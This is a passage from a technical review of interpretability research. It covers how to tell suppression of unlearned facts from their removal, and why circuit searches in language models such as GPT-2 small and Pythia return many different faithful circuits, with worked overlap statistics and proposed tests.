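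In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal measurement that could predict recovery without retraining. They compared a model's activations on questions that name a topic with its activations on the same questions without the name. The differences tend to point in similar directions for topics the model knows and in scattered directions for topics it does not.

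Across 44 or 45 unlearned models from five methods, those with greater scatter tended to recover less when the researchers put examples in the prompt (rank correlation about −0.5). But the sign of the correlation depended on the recovery test, so a single geometric score cannot replace tests of recovery.

### Separating suppression from removal

The table uses invented numbers to show how two methods can give identical results on the original questions but different results on other tests. All the questions have four choices. The last column gives accuracy on held-out facts after training on related but independent ones.

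| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Held-out facts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Method A | 25% | 60% | 82% |
| Method B | 25% | 27% | 30% |
| Model that never learned the facts | 25% | 25% | 28% |

Dividing by the original model's 90% gives recovery rates of 91% for A and 33% for B. The model that never learned the facts would score 31% by the same calculation, so it is better to subtract its accuracy first:

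- Method A: (82 − 28) / (90 − 28) = 87%
- Method B: (30 − 28) / (90 − 28) = 3%

Method A has mostly suppressed the answers. Method B may have removed the facts, but it could also have hidden each one separately or made the model harder to retrain. Trying other recovery methods on the model from B, and checking that this model can still learn new facts at a normal rate, would help rule out these alternatives.

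Suppose another method, C, gives the same results as A but changes none of the same weights. A and C may have damaged two stores of the same facts, or they may have left a single store intact and interfered with the same later step. The lack of overlap between the weights they change is consistent with both explanations.

Patching can narrow this down. If the original model still gives the answers when it receives layer 20 activations from either A or C, both methods leave enough information at that layer to produce the answers, and the suppression depends on changes to later layers. Restoring the original weights of those layers, a few at a time, would show where each method acts. If restoring the same layers brings back the answers for both, the downstream bottleneck test used for refusal can check whether the two methods also act through the same quantity.

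## Circuits: many faithful subgraphs for one task

Editing and unlearning methods change selected parts of a network, while circuit discovery keeps the selected parts and switches off the rest. Repeated searches can return several circuits that pass the same test but share few connections, even though researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task.

### How researchers find and judge circuits

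To search for a circuit, researchers treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each node to every later node that takes its output as input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Running a circuit means replacing the signal on every edge outside it. The input to each component becomes

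sum over incoming edges of [i × z + (1 − i) × z′]

Here z is the signal that the edge would otherwise carry, z′ is its replacement, and i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The replacement may be zero or the signal from a run on a corrupted prompt. Some search methods go through the edges one at a time and remove each one unless doing so would change the output by more than a threshold. Others estimate each edge's importance from gradients, or use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

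Besides being faithful and complete, a good circuit should be sparse (use few of the edges). A common test of completeness is to remove the circuit and check that the rest of the network fails. This test is weaker than Wang and colleagues' definition. A circuit can pass it while omitting a great deal, because removing one essential step is enough to stop the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues expect many circuits to be faithful, but one that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique".

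### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible subgraph. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Eighty-five of its subgraphs computed XOR perfectly when run alone.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.7 instead. Because such choices multiply across a circuit, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

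Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each candidate match by swapping these values between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

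The 85 circuits need not be minimal, so some may consist of a smaller perfect circuit plus neurons that make no difference. But choosing the sparsest circuit would not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be a reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which requiring a circuit to match the network under interventions is a stricter and better test than minimality. Nodes A and B each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's output. The two single-node circuits are the same size, so minimality gives no basis for choosing between them. If a researcher sets A to 0 when X is 1, the network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit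 with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under both interventions.

### Two circuits for choosing a name

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found many circuits per task in GPT-2 small. They challenge the assumption that each ability depends on a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism.

Their method learns a probability of keeping each edge, by minimising a weighted sum of four terms:

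loss = task error + sparsity penalty + completeness penalty + overlap penalty

The overlap penalty is the sum of the probabilities of keeping edges that an earlier circuit uses, divided by the total number of edges. It discourages each new search from reusing those edges unless doing so improves the other terms of the objective enough to offset the penalty. Signals on all edges outside the circuit are zero.

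The main example task is choosing between "Mary" and "John". An answer counts as correct if "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap between pairs of accurate circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches on the name task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

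They conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that computation is distributed across competing, partly redundant mechanisms. These mechanisms are supposed to be active in ordinary operation, unlike backup heads, which become important after damage.

Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the network can no longer do the task. This counts against B being an independent route. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or signals from outside B interfere with it. B can perform the task when the rest of the network is removed, but this doesn't show that it does so when the network runs normally.

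### How much overlap chance would produce

Chen and colleagues describe an overlap of 4.1% as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 32,491 edges, would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges

on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The two circuits share 96, which is more than seven standard deviations above the average, even though the search penalised shared edges. Without the penalty, the first two circuits from different random starting points shared 292 edges, compared with about 27 expected by chance.

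The result for 20 circuits is further from chance. The circuits have 929 edges on average, so each contains about 2.9% of all edges. The expected number of edges common to 20 random sets of this size is

32,491 × 0.0286²⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁷

The circuits have 11 in common. Random sets would also use about 14,300 different edges between them, but these circuits use only 7,382.

An intersection of 20 circuits is also a strict test for a common core. If each search independently had a 90% chance of finding a particular edge, that edge would appear in all 20 circuits only 12% of the time. The intersection could therefore contain only a few edges even if the searches usually found the same larger core.

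The 11 shared edges alone score over 90%, so the roughly 900 other edges in a typical circuit, which make the circuits look so different, add less than ten percentage points.

Treating every edge as equally likely to be in a circuit gives only a rough baseline for overlap, because some edges are useful for almost any task. Hanna and colleagues note that the edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial. A better baseline would be the overlap between circuits that the same method finds for unrelated tasks.

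### A stricter success test

Chen and colleagues also used a method called Edge Pruning with two success criteria. When the criterion was the task's own loss, the lowest overlap between any two circuits for the name task was 0.064. When circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, it was 0.340. The second set of circuits was larger, with 499 edges on average instead of 320, but the overlap expected by chance is below 1% at either size.

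They suggest that the stricter criterion only makes the method look stable, because it favours edges that preserve the rest of the output over those that perform the task. The looser criterion could equally be the problem, since it accepts circuits that reach the right answer in ways the network does not. Requiring each circuit to match the network's logit difference between the two names on every prompt would help decide between these explanations. This test is stricter than checking whether the circuit chooses the right name, but it ignores all other words.

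A third method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and also compares full output distributions. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC considered the heads in each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every one. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence of instability, but about half of a typical circuit was common to all the runs.

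### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues found that three of the 11 shared edges form a chain that scores 86.7% on its own. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, and to the output. The middle edge supplies the content that the head copies, but no edge in the chain supplies the information that normally determines where the head attends.

Head 10.7 is surprising in such a circuit because it normally lowers the logits of words that have already appeared, including the correct name. A likely explanation is that the head gives every position equal weight when nothing guides its attention. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. This would be a degenerate solution, because the circuit would pass the test by using the head in a way the intact network does not. Measuring the head's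 attention and each name's logit separately would test this explanation.

Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise intact network:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two of the three from the intact network ruins performance, so the edges are not dispensable as a group. The interaction contrast for each pair is about −0.68, with the negative sign expected from redundancy.

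This is odd for three links in a chain, since breaking one should do as much damage as breaking all three. The edges must also matter through other connections. Accuracy is a pass/fail measure, so it may also fail to show a large fall in the logit difference after the first removal. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged network usually scores the wrong name higher, so the removals have done more than erase the correct name's lead.

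Chen and colleagues argue that the core seems essential only because the task mixes two templates. In one, the correct name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and in the other it comes second ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). When they searched for circuits on each template separately, they found accurate ones that used none of the three edges. On the mixed task, no search that excluded all three edges produced a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

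But separating the templates makes the task easier. If the correct name always comes first, a circuit can score 100% by choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. Mixing the templates rules out this shortcut. A simple check is to test each template's circuit on the other template, where a circuit that relied on the shortcut would get every answer wrong.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another. For some pairs of versions of the name task, each version's circuit failed on the other. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends searching each template separately because different templates activate different circuits. The network may really use different mechanisms for different templates, but a search on a single template can also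 find a circuit that exploits that template.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. Suppose six edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to a score, and a circuit needs a total of 7. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 each reach that total, and no two pairs share an edge. A large network has so many subsets of edges that some should have almost the same total effect.

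The proof represents the effect of a circuit as a list of D numbers, one for each logit on each prompt. It assumes that edges contribute additively and that no edge changes any number by more than B. For circuits with s edges, each number must lie between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into bins of width δ gives at most about

K = (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

combinations of bins. If there are more than K circuits with s edges, at least two must fall into the same combination, so their effects differ by at most δ on every number. A further count gives a condition under which two such circuits also have little overlap. If the correct answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits do not change it.

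The counting step shows only that two circuits resemble each other. Two unfaithful circuits could belong to the same combination, so the proof establishes faithfulness by separately assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to those of the full network. It also treats the network as linear around its normal state, although the circuits in the experiments omit about 96% of the edges.

The proof can also cover only a limited number of outputs. It counts one edge for each attention head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even with only two bins per number, D numbers have 2ᴰ possible combinations, so the proof cannot guarantee a match on 156 or more numbers. GPT-2 small produces about 50,000 logits for a single prompt, but the proof could at best cover the two names' logits on a few dozen prompts. Using the full graph of 32,491 edges would raise the limit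 but still not cover all the logits for one prompt. The guarantee therefore disappears as the success test becomes stricter, which fits the Edge Pruning results, although similar circuits may still exist without it.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would describe many ways of reaching the same total. These could exist because the computation is distributed across many edges that each contribute a little, or because there is a downstream bottleneck. They do not require several independent mechanisms.

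### Circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) also found different circuits for one task, but concluded that they perform the same computation. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.

In their main task, copying, the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They used five conditions: four sets of words, grouped by how often each word occurs in the training data, and a mix of the sets. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They replaced the signals outside a circuit with signals from corrupted prompts, not zeros, and counted an answer as correct only if the right word was the model's top prediction.

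In the largest model, circuits from different samples of the same frequency band overlapped by only 0.385, slightly more than the average overlap of 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on new prompts rather than from specialisation by band.

Makou and colleagues then tested the edges that appeared in only one condition. They added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy:

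transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere, and one near 0 means they are specialised. The result was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.93 to 0.97 in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

In the largest model, whole circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but those from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99 and the size pattern did not recur.

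In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in all five recovered only 67% in the 160-million-parameter model and 14% in the largest. A particular search may therefore leave out some edges in the larger core, probably because other edges can replace them.

### Could the test have found separate mechanisms?

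A transfer test is useful only if it can detect when there is more than one mechanism, so Makou and colleagues built a case with two. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue was for copying a word from the prompt, and the other was for ignoring the prompt and using a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying rule, while ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised one.

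In those six models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, though it might miss subtler differences in a pretrained model.

Makou and colleagues also show that a coarse evaluation can hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. Doing this instead of keeping only the selected edges raised the strict core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, so most of the core's apparent success in the largest model came from edges outside it.

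Circuits can also look more alike when compared by components rather than edges. The two name-task circuits that share 4.1% of their edges share 64.2% of their components. Each uses about 70% of all components, so an overlap of about 54% would be expected by chance.

The transfer results do not establish the "one mechanism" claimed in the title. Suppose a model had two copying routes that each worked for both common and rare words. A circuit through either route would transfer, so the test would find no specialisation despite there being two routes. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not settle whether the models contain independent pathways.

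Swapping residual-stream activations between frequency bands also changed the output to match the swapped-in activations. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation almost determines the next word, so they are weak evidence about the earlier steps.

Removing whole circuits gives stronger evidence about whether there are independent routes. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. If there were a complete second route outside the circuit, it should have preserved the behaviour, unless the corrupted signals interfered with it.

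Different analyses may find circuits that are not interchangeable, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found when it varied seven choices in the analysis. The parts that circuits share may also have little to do with the particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components recur across examples but are not specific to a task. Removing one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task roughly as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did.

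### Where the studies disagree and how to decide

Chen and colleagues treat circuits with different edges as different mechanisms, while Makou and colleagues treat circuits as equivalent if one can perform the other's function. They also test success differently. A circuit passes more easily if it only has to choose between two names while all other signals are zero than if it has to produce one exact word while the other edges carry corrupted signals. This may be partly why 11 edges are nearly enough for the name task, while the strict core in the largest Pythia model recovers only 14% of its circuits' accuracy.

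A direct test would divide the edges of two circuits, A and B, into those found only in A, only in B, and in both. The researcher would remove each group from the otherwise intact network and measure the change in a graded score, such as the logit difference.

| Edges removed | Two independent routes | One shared core | Many small contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | Little effect | Little effect | Moderate loss |
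| Only in B | Little effect | Little effect | Moderate loss |
| Only in A and only in B | Behaviour stops | Little effect | About the sum of the two losses |
| In both A and B | Little effect | Behaviour stops | Small loss if they are few |

Removing equal numbers of random edges would show how much damage to expect from the number of edges removed alone. If there might be a third route, the researcher should include circuits from further searches.

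The results for the three-edge core resemble the bottom row, because removing a few shared edges stopped the behaviour. This favours a shared core over independent routes. But one of the three edges connects the input to the first MLP, so the removals may have damaged the network's performance in general. Measuring the effect on unrelated text would show whether the damage is specific to the task.

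### A procedure for competing circuits

A researcher who has found several circuits can begin with tests that need no new search method:

1. Repeat the search on new samples of prompts and with new random seeds. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Record how often each edge appears, and compare the overlap with chance and with circuits for unrelated tasks.
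2. Exchange the circuits. Run each one on the prompts used to find the others, keeping only the selected edges. Include a case with two known mechanisms to check that the test can detect a difference.
3. Test the intersection. Run the edges common to all the circuits, and then the edges found in most of them. Remove the common edges from the intact network singly, in pairs and all together.
4. Tighten the success test. Require the circuits to match the network's graded output on each prompt, then its full output distribution, and then its response when individual components change. Add new templates that rule out shortcuts.

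Counting how often each edge appears across repeated searches is more informative than looking only at the edges that appear every time. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) did this for image classifiers and found that 34.5% of edges appeared in 90% to 100% of searches for the same class.

A researcher who adopts a stricter test should repeat the search, because the old circuits may all fail it. If the new circuits overlap much more than the old ones did, much of the earlier variety probably came from the looser test. If they still differ but can replace one another, removing the edges they share and the edges unique to each can show whether they are independent routes or rely on a common core.

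Prompts on which the network is uncertain should be analysed separately, because they could make it seem to have more alternative circuits than it would on prompts with clear answers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.
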